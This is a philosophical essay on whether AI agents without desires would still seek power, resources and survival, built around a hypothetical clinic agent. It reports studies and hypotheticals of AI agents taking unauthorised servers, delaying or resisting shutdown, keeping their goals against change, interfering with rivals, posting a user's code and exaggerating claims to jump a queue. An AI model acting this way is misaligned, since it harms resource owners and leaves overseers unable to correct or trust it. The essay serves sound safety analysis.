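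Sharadin accepts the principle about reasons but rejects the premise about resources. In a footnote, he says he will ignore any differences between goals, desires and ends, and calls this stipulation harmless. I agree that it is harmless for his question, which is what agents have reason to do. But an argument about what moves agents could not safely ignore those differences, because Humeans and anti-Humeans disagree about whether every end requires a desire.

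On the most common account of promotion, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. Philosophers have found it hard to say what the baseline is. Suppose it is the probability of success if the agent does nothing. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing more, because any follow-up will annoy the committee. Doing nothing clearly promotes Artie's goal, but this baseline implies that it doesn't, since doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

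The baseline might instead be the probability of success just before the agent acts. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that Artie will publish regularly, a 10% chance of publishing sporadically and a 2% chance of not publishing at all. The chances of tenure in these cases are 95%, 75% and 0.1%, so the overall chance beforehand is

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911.

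Since 75% is less than 91.1%, this account implies that publishing sporadically would set back Artie's goal of getting tenure. That can't be right, because publishing sporadically is far better than not publishing.

Sharadin's solution is to compare actions in pairs. For example, publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Similarly, acquiring extreme levels of resources would promote nearly any goal compared with acquiring none. But he argues that this should worry us only if agents will often have to choose between those two options, which we could prevent by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. He imagines a man called Brett who has a reason to eat people rather than poison, almost whatever he wants. That gives us a reason to avoid Brett only if people and poison are likely to be his only options.

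The claim that extreme resources are more useful than moderate ones would be more worrying, but Sharadin thinks it is false for many goals. A million dollars is no more useful than one dollar if you want a stick of gum from the corner shop, and a fortune would get in your way if you want to be middle class.

Bostrom's paperclip example suggests a reply to the case of the gum. Having a million dollars would make you very slightly more likely to get the gum, because you could pay someone to open the shop if it were shut. Sharadin answers that having resources is different from pursuing them. Trying to make a million dollars takes time and could go badly wrong, so it isn't a sensible way to get gum. He thinks pursuing resources might not be sensible even for open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. An agent with a good computer might calculate more digits by just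 starting to calculate than by trying to take over the world's energy supply.

This answer depends on how many resources the attempt would use. Bostrom expects it to use far fewer as technology improves, because one spacecraft that could copy itself would be enough to start collecting resources across the universe. Sharadin's argument is more convincing for agents whose abilities are closer to ours. He is also right that Bostrom needs some claim about how many goals are open-ended. But the full range of possible goals may matter less here than the goals people actually give AI agents, some of which, such as increasing a company's profits, have no natural stopping point.

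The other main account of promotion, based on direction of fit, holds that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If an agent's goal is to count every grain of sand, each grain it counts brings the world closer to matching that goal. Acquiring a thousand computers doesn't bring the world any closer until the computers start counting. On this account, gathering resources promotes a goal only if the goal itself involves having them.

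But buying a train ticket doesn't bring you any closer to the coast either. An account on which you have no reason to buy the ticket leaves out much of what we normally mean by an instrumental reason. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of this account usually combine it with the probabilistic account. When they do, his case depends on his argument about pairs of actions.

### More options, for most goals

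Mathematical versions of the argument count how many possible goals each choice would be best for, without using the word "promote". In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind about reinforcement learning. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney describes their setting as one in which an agent moves forever through a finite set of states and aims for the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

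Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to a single room, and the right corridor leads to a hall from which the robot can choose any of three other rooms. It stays in whichever room it enters, and its reward depends only on that room. If we draw each room's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, there is no chance of a tie, and each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best policy is to go to that room, so the right corridor is the best choice with probability 3/4.

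The result doesn't depend on the sizes of the rewards. Rewards of 9, 6, 4 and 1, for example, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The left-hand room gets the 9 in 6 of these, and one of the right-hand rooms gets it in the other 18. If the left-hand room stands for being shut down, and the others for things the robot could do if it kept running, then the robot does best by avoiding shutdown under three-quarters of the possible reward functions. With 99 rooms on the right, this would be true of 99% of them.

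These figures depend on how we count the possibilities. If the three rooms on the right differ only in the colour of their walls, it's odd to draw their rewards independently, because most goals would treat them alike. If all three always had the same reward, the probability that the best policy goes right would be only one half. This probability also doesn't measure how strongly a goal favours going right. If the highest reward is 8.9 on the left and 9 on the right, the best policy goes right but gains very little.

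This calculation doesn't require the robot to want anything. The best policy would still usually go right if the rewards were just numbers in a notebook. This makes the result very general, but also harder to apply to a real agent, whose policy may be far from the best one for its reward. Turner himself later argued that training on a reward needn't produce an agent that pursues that reward, and the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin is an example. To predict a trained agent's behavior from the theorems, we would have to know that it does nearly as well as possible by some standard, and that this standard is like one drawn at random.

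Even then, the theorems would be only part of a case for expecting catastrophe. The argument that David Thorstad examines in *What power seeking theorems do not show* also depends on the claims that AI systems' power-seeking would grow until humanity had lost all its power, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that people like to keep their options open too, and that an agent could do so without being willing to cause a catastrophe to keep them open.

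### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow separates Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power and resources would be valuable for an agent to have and the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but won't try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Only the claim about what is rational to pursue helps predict what an agent will do.

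Some people reply that acquiring resources would have only minor downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming the downsides are minor means assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a fair warning, but some downsides don't depend much on what the agent wants. Almost any agent with a deadline would prefer a faster and more reliable way to get resources, and greater ability would probably provide one.

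Gallow then imagines an agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how well it would satisfy Sia, and makes three assumptions about what we expect these numbers to be. We expect the same utility on average for every outcome, we consider values above and below that average equally likely, and learning how much Sia likes one outcome doesn't change what we expect for the others. Sia always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

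If Sia makes a single choice between two options, each is equally likely to be the better one, however different their consequences. The robot's probability of going right is 3/4 rather than 1/2 because it can choose again once it gets there, using the same desires. If a die, instead of the robot, picked one of the three rooms on the right, the robot would be comparing one reward with the average of three, and on Gallow's assumptions it would be equally likely to prefer either side.

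With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. He assumes here that the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The spread in our estimate of an option's expected utility is then

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. For an option with one certain outcome the spread is σ. For an option with four equally likely outcomes it is σ/2, because good and bad outcomes tend to cancel out. The certain option is more likely to have an extreme value, so it is more often the best option and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, since Sia can't know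 what a more intelligent Sia would decide.

Sia is also biased towards options that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia sees one prize a day for ten days, and can either take it and end the game or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, there is a 90% chance that it is better to wait on the first day.

An agent with randomly chosen desires can be more likely to risk its survival than to protect it. Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, who on each turn can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if Sia survives. More possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so randomly chosen desires are more likely to favour roulette.

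Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose Sia will later choose between A and B, and could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose A. Sia might care about the change itself, so Gallow treats getting A with the old desires and getting A with the new ones as separate outcomes. Keeping its desires lets Sia get whichever it prefers of A and B, while changing them leaves only A with the new desires. If the values Sia assigns to these three outcomes all come from the same distribution, it will prefer to keep its desires with probability 2/3.

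Gallow concludes that these biases offer weak support at best for Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Likewise, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, without being likely to do either. Gallow also cannot say how often Sia would face each kind of decision.

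Gallow grants Bostrom two large assumptions. The first is that Sia's desires are like a random sample, although Gallow thinks an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task. The second is that Sia has desires at all. Gallow asks why a system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it, and then sets the question aside. His results therefore don't apply to such a system unless its choices still maximise some utility function.

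### Tarsney's measure of power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis, and he assumes less about the agent's goals. He requires only that no outcome has a special status in advance, that we can't rule out any kind of utility function, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

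Suppose there are three outcomes. With a small budget, an agent can give any one outcome a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With a large budget, it can give its choice 80%, leaving 10% each. An agent that isn't indifferent between all three must prefer the large budget, since it gets a better chance of its favourite outcome, whatever that is. Tarsney proves that this holds whenever one position expands the range of available lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) in every direction. If the position adds some lotteries and removes none, but doesn't expand the range in every direction, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it, but isn't certain to.

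He thinks this partly vindicates Bostrom. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery remains. If an agent could get roughly the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival never narrows the range of lotteries it can choose from and usually widens it. Free information can't narrow the range either, because the agent could always ignore it. The case for resources is a little weaker because it requires idealising them as something that would help with any goal.

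Real choices usually open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power could predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose. A case with four outcomes shows why. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest with 1/6.

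| The agent's utilities | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other three | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which position it would prefer.

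This matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most expected utility maximisers would be inclined to seek such power unless doing so had very large downsides or their prospects were already excellent. If AI agents instead live among many others of similar strength, as people do, Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

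Tarsney also leaves out agents with preferences about their own actions. An agent that hated seeking power might refuse to do it even when power would bring better outcomes. One agent can also have power without reducing another's. In his example, very deferential friends ordering a pizza each have complete power over the toppings, because the others would agree to anything. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random.

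He assumes only that his agents maximise the expected value of a utility function over outcomes, so they need not have desires in any rich sense. The function does have to be about outcomes, though. The twitching robot also maximises a utility function, but it would never protect its battery, because that would take movements that aren't on its list.

### The timing problem

Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities won't change. Bostrom thinks agents would try to prevent such changes, because they can better achieve their goals by keeping those goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to try to prevent them.

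Imagine an agent whose final goal is to translate a novel, which will take it two days. On Monday evening, halfway through, it learns that an overnight update will replace this goal with sorting photographs unless it clicks "cancel". It doesn't click, and on Tuesday it sorts photographs. The agent worked on the translation while that was its goal, and stopped only when it no longer had that goal. According to Southan and colleagues, an agent that abandons its goal in this way never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

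Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. Calling the agent foolish for giving up a great novel for a pile of photographs is a criticism of its ends. Bostrom can't rely on such criticism, since his argument is supposed to apply to an agent with any end, however pointless. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal normally helps an agent achieve it, but they claim that an agent breaks no rule of means-rationality by abandoning the goal.

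The natural reply is that the agent goes wrong on Monday evening, when it still has the goal of translating the novel, knows that the update will prevent this, and could stop the update with one click. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the same argument about an agent that cares only about maximising a utility function. If the agent can predict that an action will change the function, it won't take that action, because afterwards it would no longer be maximising the original one.

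Southan and colleagues can answer that the novel goes untranslated only on Tuesday, when the agent no longer has the goal of translating it. Whether this is a good answer depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose you want to go to Lisbon tomorrow. Tonight you could throw away your passport or take a pill that removes your wish to go. Both are equally bad if you care about getting to Lisbon, but the pill is harmless if you care only about not being disappointed tomorrow.

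We can put the difference in terms of how an agent scores its plans. Let Vₜ be the standard that the agent's goals set at time t, and let sₜ be the state of the world at that time. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal maximises

V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

By this standard, clicking "cancel" leads to 600 translated pages and not clicking leads to 300, so the agent clicks. An agent that counts only V₀(s₀), the pages it translates today, gets 300 either way and doesn't care about the update. An agent that judges each day by whatever goal it has on that day maximises

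V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

and might welcome a change to some goal that is very easy to satisfy.

The reply seems right for an agent that now cares about the future. Such an agent has a reason to prevent the change to its goal, and on Stalnaker's account of desire it is also disposed to do so, whether or not failing to would be irrational. But Southan and colleagues are right that this doesn't follow from skill at choosing means. Bostrom must also assume that the agent's present goal covers times when it may no longer have that goal, and that the goal motivates it now.

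Even agents like this will sometimes change their final goals on purpose. Bostrom's examples include an agent that makes itself value keeping promises so that others will trust it, and one that deletes part of its goals because storing them takes more resources than they are likely to be worth. People do this when they decide to have a child, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom's argument covers only final goals, because an intelligent agent should readily drop an instrumental goal that is no longer useful. Anthropic's research model may have done this when it gave up on the flag, if getting the flag was only a means of doing what the assignment required.

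### What each step needs

The steps of Bostrom's argument make different demands on the agent:

1. **The agent has a final goal.** Any goal at all will do, if it is about results and extends into the future. It needn't involve feeling.
2. **Survival, resources and an unchanged goal would help.** This needs only a standard for ranking results. Turner's theorems apply to the best policy by such a standard, even if nothing in the agent represents it.
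3. **The agent has an instrumental reason to seek them.** The goal must be the agent's own, but on Sharadin's principle it doesn't matter whether it is a desire.
4. **The agent recognises the reason.** This takes means-end beliefs and no desire.
5. **The agent acts on the reason.** According to the Humean theory, this takes a desire. Anti-Humeans think that a judgement could be enough. To protect its goal from change, the agent must also care now about what happens after the change.
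6. **The agent will probably seek survival, resources and the preservation of its goals.** This follows if the earlier steps hold and the costs aren't too high. An agent could also behave this way without steps 3 to 5, if training gave it a policy that does well by a standard that favours such behaviour.

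## Would an agent without desires still seek power and survival?

Suppose a clinic gives an AI agent four servers and tells it to keep the clinic's online booking service running for a week. On Wednesday, traffic jumps. The agent estimates that the service now has a 60% chance of staying online through the week, and that four more servers would raise this to 95%. The clinic's research team has four servers that look idle. The agent's password works on them, but nobody has given it permission to use them. On Friday evening, an engineer plans to switch the agent off for an hour to update it.

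Bostrom's argument implies that the agent has an instrumental reason to take the servers, and perhaps to delay the update. Whether it would act on that reason may depend on what drives its behavior. It might have a standing desire for the service to run, an intention to carry out the task, or a belief that it ought to do so. Or it might have only learned routines, with nothing inside it that represents the service.

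### A standing desire

On Stalnaker's account, an agent that wants the service to run is disposed to do whatever would keep it running if its beliefs were true. It believes the research team's servers would help, so it will take them unless some other desire outweighs this one. It would take them even to raise the chance that the service keeps running from 98% to 99%, if doing so didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

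The update is different because the agent wants the service to run and may not care who runs it. If it expects the service to keep running for an hour without it, it has no reason to resist. If it expects a failure, it might delay the engineer or write a small program to watch the service while the agent is off. A standing desire also doesn't end with the task, so if the clinic decides to close the service the following Monday, the agent will still be disposed to keep it open.

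### An intention that the agent can drop

Philosophers connect intentions to means through a rule of means-end coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), there is considerable agreement that you violate some requirement if you intend an end, believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, and don't intend that means. On the "wide-scope" reading, the requirement is only to avoid this combination:

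not [intend E, and believe that you will do E only if you intend M, and not intend M]

A politician might intend to stay in power and believe that this requires killing a rival. The rule doesn't require him to kill anyone, because he can also satisfy it by giving up that intention. The clinic's agent has the same option. If it concludes that the service can't survive on four servers, it can leave the other servers alone, drop its intention and tell the clinic that the service will probably fail.

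The rule also applies less often than one might expect. If you intend to go to Alaska and could either fly or sail, you can coherently refuse to fly. On Wednesday the agent still has a 60% chance with the servers it was given, so the rule doesn't yet require it to take more. Some philosophers go further. Suppose you believe you will arrive on time only if you steal your neighbour's car, but you see a very small chance of making it by bike. They think you can rationally refuse to steal the car and still intend to be on time. On their view, the agent could likewise carry on with four servers and still intend to succeed. A desire gives an agent reason to do anything that improves its odds, so it gives the agent much more reason to collect resources than the rule of coherence does.

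An agent can avoid intending the means by dropping the end only if it is able to drop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers a politician who can change neither his intention nor his belief that carrying it out requires killing his rival, so he can satisfy the rule only by intending to kill him. Bratman answers that our reason to be coherent comes from our reason to govern ourselves, and that a person who can't revise an end is no longer governing himself there. This may show that the politician has no reason to intend the killing, but lacking a reason wouldn't stop him from intending it.

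An AI agent could end up in a similar position if its training never rewarded giving up. Anthropic's impossible training tasks, which reward a model for accepting failure, might help prevent this. But an agent that tries to give up, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, may still be unable to stop because the surrounding software's abort command doesn't work.

Another objection is that the wide-scope rule treats every way of becoming coherent alike. The agent could also satisfy the rule by deciding, without any new evidence, that four servers will be enough. That would be good for the research team and bad for the patients, and it seems less rational than either taking the servers or dropping the task.

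Coherence doesn't explain much of what current agents do when they exceed their instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, gave agents 286 tasks, all of which they could complete without going beyond what the user had authorised. In one, a user whose program wouldn't compile told the agent to consult a forum, and the agent posted some of the user's code there. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate was almost the same whether the models reasoned briefly (19.3%) or at length (19.1%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may have helped, or the agents that asked may already have been more careful.

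### The intention with which an agent acts

The intentions discussed so far are commitments to do something. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the intention *with which* an agent acts, as when someone writes with the intention of finishing a paper. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it were also certain to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would be just as happy not to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

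In the formal version, π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ is one it could have followed instead, and U is its utility. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if there is a set of outcomes Y that includes it, and a set of circumstances W that includes the actual ones, for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W as it would be under π]

and no smaller Y or W would do.

Suppose the clinic agent's utility is 1 if the service lasts the week and 0 if it doesn't. Taking the servers has an expected utility of 0.95, and leaving them has 0.60. Suppose also that the extra servers make the difference in 35% of the possible circumstances and never do any harm. If the service were guaranteed to stay up in exactly those circumstances, even without the extra servers, leaving them would also score 0.95. Guaranteeing it in fewer circumstances would leave the score below 0.95, and guaranteeing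 it in more would be unnecessary. The agent therefore takes the servers with the intention of keeping the service up.

Suppose taking the servers also delays the research team's results. The agent still scores 0.60 for leaving the servers alone if we hold only the delay fixed, so the delay is an unintended side effect.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention covers means as well as ends. They describe a robot that intentionally resists being switched off while fetching coffee. If someone guaranteed that it would stay on, it would not need to resist. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects the agent's utility. These are also the conditions under which an agent could have an incentive to control something as a means, so the definition closely links intentions to instrumental goals.

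However, Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't give us an intention without a desire. They say it captures the kind of intent that requires the agent to desire the outcome. It also takes the agent's utility function as given, so the agent can't drop its end the way it could drop a commitment of Bratman's kind.

Their behavioural version of the definition needs no utility function. It says that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change the agent's behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that maximises its utility however circumstances change, and that departs from an alternative policy only for a strict gain. They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended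 the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help.

Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have alerted the model to what the text was about, or changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. A test at the clinic could go wrong in the same way. If the agent leaves the servers alone after being told that the service is certain to stay up, it may be doing so only because the message revealed that someone is watching.

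### A belief that the agent ought to do the task

If the agent acts because it believes it ought to keep the service running, what it does on Wednesday depends on whether it thinks this duty extends to taking the servers. Philosophers say that a reason to pursue an end often "transmits" to the means. A simple version is that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever is necessary for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several problems for such principles.

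The means may be objectionable. Suppose you have a reason to improve a college's policies, but every change requires unanimous approval and one old don always refuses, so you could improve them only by killing him. Someone can keep the simple principle by reasoning backwards that, since the improvement requires a killing, it isn't true that you ought to make it. The clinic's agent might similarly conclude that it isn't true that it ought to keep the service running if the service can survive only on servers the agent has no right to use.

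A means may also be unlikely to work. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, but if he accepts the invitation he will probably never write the review, so perhaps he shouldn't accept. Or the means may be unnecessary. If one drug is sure to relieve a patient's pain, a doctor has no reason to add a second that would only provide part of the same relief, even if it is cheap. Similarly, an agent that is certain its four servers are enough has no reason of this kind to take four more. But as with Bostrom's paperclips, an agent is seldom completely certain.

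The reasons for a belief about what one ought to do can also limit which actions it supports. If the agent thinks it ought to keep the service running because the clinic asked it to, that request supports using the four servers the clinic provided, but not servers that belong to somebody else. Some reasons are reasons to respect a value even when doing so doesn't promote it. The agent might leave the research team's servers alone out of respect for the team's claim to them, even if taking four would stop another agent from taking eight.

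Such a belief can still be dangerous. An agent that thought it ought to protect patients' bookings no matter what would take the servers, delay the update and believe it had done the right thing.

A Humean can object that desires can set the same limits. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the example of robbing a bank. Its author would find the money useful for many goals, but wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because the author also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, the clinic's agent might want the service to run and also be averse to using other people's servers.

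It may seem that a limit of this kind is weaker, because a stronger desire can override it. Let v be how much the agent wants the service to last the week and c how averse it is to taking the servers. It takes them if the expected gain is greater than the cost:

0.35v > c

If v is 2 and c is 1, the gain is 0.7, which is less than c, so the agent leaves the servers alone. If the clinic then starts taking emergency calls through the service and v rises to 4, the gain is 1.4 and the agent takes the servers.

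But people weigh duties against each other too, and most would break a promise to save a life. A Humean agent could also want something more specific, such as for the service to run on the servers the clinic has provided. Taking other servers wouldn't satisfy that desire. The Humean objection therefore succeeds, and on either view an agent can respect limits.

The two kinds of limit might still differ in how an agent could lose them. On Sinhababu's view, reasoning can remove a desire only if another desire is among the premises. A clever argument that the research team's claim doesn't matter might therefore leave the agent's aversion unchanged. If the limit came only from a belief, the same argument could remove it, although a good argument could also give the agent a limit it had lacked.

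The content of an agent's limits also matters. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) put pairs of agents into simulated workplaces where each had its own job but also had technical permission to interfere with the other's. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes, even when it would have been advantageous, though Opus 5.5 may have recognised the test. About 88% of the reasons they gave concerned harm or fairness, and only about 28% concerned whose job it was. An agent that avoids harm but doesn't care about ownership might see nothing wrong with taking servers that nobody is using.

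### Learned routines

Now suppose the agent has only routines it learned over thousands of simulated weeks of maintenance. When the load passes a certain level, it logs in to any server that accepts its password. When a disk fills up, it deletes old files. On Wednesday it takes over the research team's servers with no further goal, and it would take them even if the clinic had already closed the service.

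This agent would resist the update only if something similar had earned reward in training. For example, if interrupted agents scored badly in the simulations, training might have strengthened a habit of postponing restarts. An agent can therefore gather resources and avoid shutdown without representing a goal, but only in situations similar enough to its training. If a password stops working, this agent will probably try it again or move on to another routine, while the agent with a desire will look for another way in.

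Whether agents look for new means is something researchers can test. In Kanchi's main experiment, two agents each had to finish a software release by a deadline, using a small shared pool of machines. Either could cancel the other's work. In the competitive version, an agent's reward was

50 + (its own score − its rival's score) / 2

so reducing a rival's score from 100 to 0 was worth 50 points. Kanchi varied whether the prompt listed the actions that would harm the rival, and whether it spelled out what they would gain. The table gives the number of episodes out of 52 in which an agent in the competitive version interfered with its rival.

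| What the prompt contained | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of actions against the rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These actions, without what they would gain | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| These actions and what they would gain | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had a tool for cancelling the rival's work in every episode, but none used it unless the prompt listed the option. An agent that badly wanted to win and searched widely for means should sometimes have found it anyway. In 88% of the cases of interference, the agents' written reasoning mentioned the reward formula or how they stood against the rival, so they weren't just following routines. They seem to have worked out which of the listed options served the goal, without searching much beyond them. At least one other agent, Mythos 5, did search further when it looked for a way to open a PyPI account.

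### Are skill at long tasks and wanting the same fact?

Keeping a service running for a week may take more than routines, because a security certificate might expire or an update might break the database. In 2023 the AI researcher Nate Soares argued from cases like this that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact. He meant wanting only in the behavioural sense of reliably reaching an outcome despite obstacles. We don't think a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk as if it did if it spat out oranges, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in.

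The argument is that the world is too complicated for anyone to plan a long task completely in advance. Something will go wrong, and an agent will succeed only if it keeps returning to the same target after each setback. Soares added that this target needn't be the one the developers intended, and that such an agent would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a system can be good at answering the question "What would achieve X?" without wanting X. A model might suggest taking the research team's servers if asked what would do most to keep the booking service running, and closing the service if asked what would save the most electricity. If a program asks the model the first question every hour and carries out the answers, the service may well survive the week, even though the model has no preference about whether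 it does.

Christiano thought Soares was using "want" in two senses. If wanting X only means proposing good ways to achieve X when a prompt asks for them, people can change what the AI wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments for danger apply only to an AI whose wants people can't control or test. Christiano did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. He thought a model that earns high reward in many settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it.

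Soares responded to the idea of a mere adviser with the example of a chess program. Nobody can ask the program for all its moves at the start of a game, because the opponent has too many possible replies. Someone has to consult it after each move, and then the program is in effect playing the game. Christiano's supporters could accept this and still say that asking the program a different question would produce different play.

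Whether a model has desires matters more for shutting it down than for whether it takes resources. Suppose a clinic uses a program that carries out a model's best answer, and that answer is to take over some servers. The program will take them whether or not the model wants anything. If the model only ever answers the question it is given, an engineer can later change the question or switch everything off, unless an earlier answer was to lock the engineer out. The whole system would then have resisted shutdown, even though the model inside it had no lasting goal.

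The long tasks that agents complete in 2026 support part of Soares's claim. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers earlier attempts. Agents that succeed at such tasks must keep returning to the same target after setbacks. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

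But a week of maintenance might not be one long task in METR's sense. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task. If the clinic's problems are unrelated, an agent could handle the week as a series of short jobs, without a goal that lasts all week. It would need something that lasts beyond a single job if Tuesday's repair caused Thursday's failure.

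METR's tasks are also well specified, with clear success criteria, so completing them is weak evidence about whether an agent would hold on to a target against its user's wishes. The evidence on that question is closer to Christiano's view. Anthropic's research model searched persistently for the flag, but in replays it readily gave up once it had permission to quit. It was skilled at getting around obstacles, but it doesn't seem to have treated permission to stop as one.

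### Building the parts of an agent separately

If a system can work out how to reach a goal without wanting it, engineers might be able to build the planning and the wanting as separate systems. *Decomposing agency* divides an agent into goals, the capacity to act, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan. One person usually supplies all four, but not always. Someone who follows a coach's plan supplies the goal and does the work, while a good coach sets aside any goals of their own. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes.

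The clinic could divide its agent in the same way. A manager writes down the goal, one system monitors the servers, a planning model proposes actions, and a simple program carries out those that use only the four servers. A commenter on *Decomposing agency* concludes that a planning system without final goals avoids instrumental convergence. That may be true of the planner alone, but the whole system still has a goal. The planner will propose taking the research team's servers if that is the best way to reach the goal, and the system leaves them alone only because the simple program won't carry out the proposal.

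Such a check may also miss other ways of gaining an advantage. Kanchi tested one in a simulated security team where two agents competed for a place in a queue. The check was a fixed rule that blocked every action on the rival's case. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 episodes, and in 15 it made its rival miss a deadline the rival could have met. With the rule, both numbers fell to zero. But agents still sometimes exaggerated how serious their own case was to move up the queue, which the rule couldn't stop because it only covered actions on the rival's case.

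It's also unclear how cleanly an agent's parts can be separated. An agent's goals affect what it decides to find out, so its awareness of its situation is tied to those goals. Another commenter expects parts that have developed together to work better than an arbitrary mixture. Developers might also train a planner to be so good at pursuing other people's goals that it accidentally acquires a goal of its own, which would then distort its advice. A year later, one of the piece's co-authors wrote that it raises many more questions than it answers.

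### Does it matter whether we call it a desire?

The four agents at the clinic can now be compared directly.

| What moves the agent | Does it take the servers? | Does it resist the update? | What would make it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standing desire that the service run | Yes, if it thinks they would help and no other desire outweighs this | If it expects the service to fail without it | Losing the desire, or a stronger desire |
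| An intention to do the task | Coherence requires this only if it thinks they are necessary and keeps its intention | The same | The end of the week, or dropping the task |
| A belief that it ought to do the task | If it thinks its duty extends that far | The same | A change in what it thinks it ought to do |
| Learned routines | If similar actions earned reward in training | The same | A situation its routines don't cover |

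These differences could come from the kinds of state involved, or from three features that happen to vary with them: the goal's scope (including how long it lasts and which means it rules out), its persistence (what the agent will push through before giving up), and how widely the agent searches for means. We can test this by holding all three features fixed.

Suppose each agent's goal is to keep this service running until Sunday midnight on any server it can reach. It considers every means it can think of and stops only when it succeeds or the deadline passes. The agent with the desire takes the servers. The agent with the intention does too, because it won't drop the task and has no objection to the means, and so does the agent with the belief, because it thinks its duty covers any server it can reach. If the goal covers only the four servers the clinic provided, all three agents leave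 the others alone. Whether we call the state a desire, an intention or a belief makes no difference to what they do.

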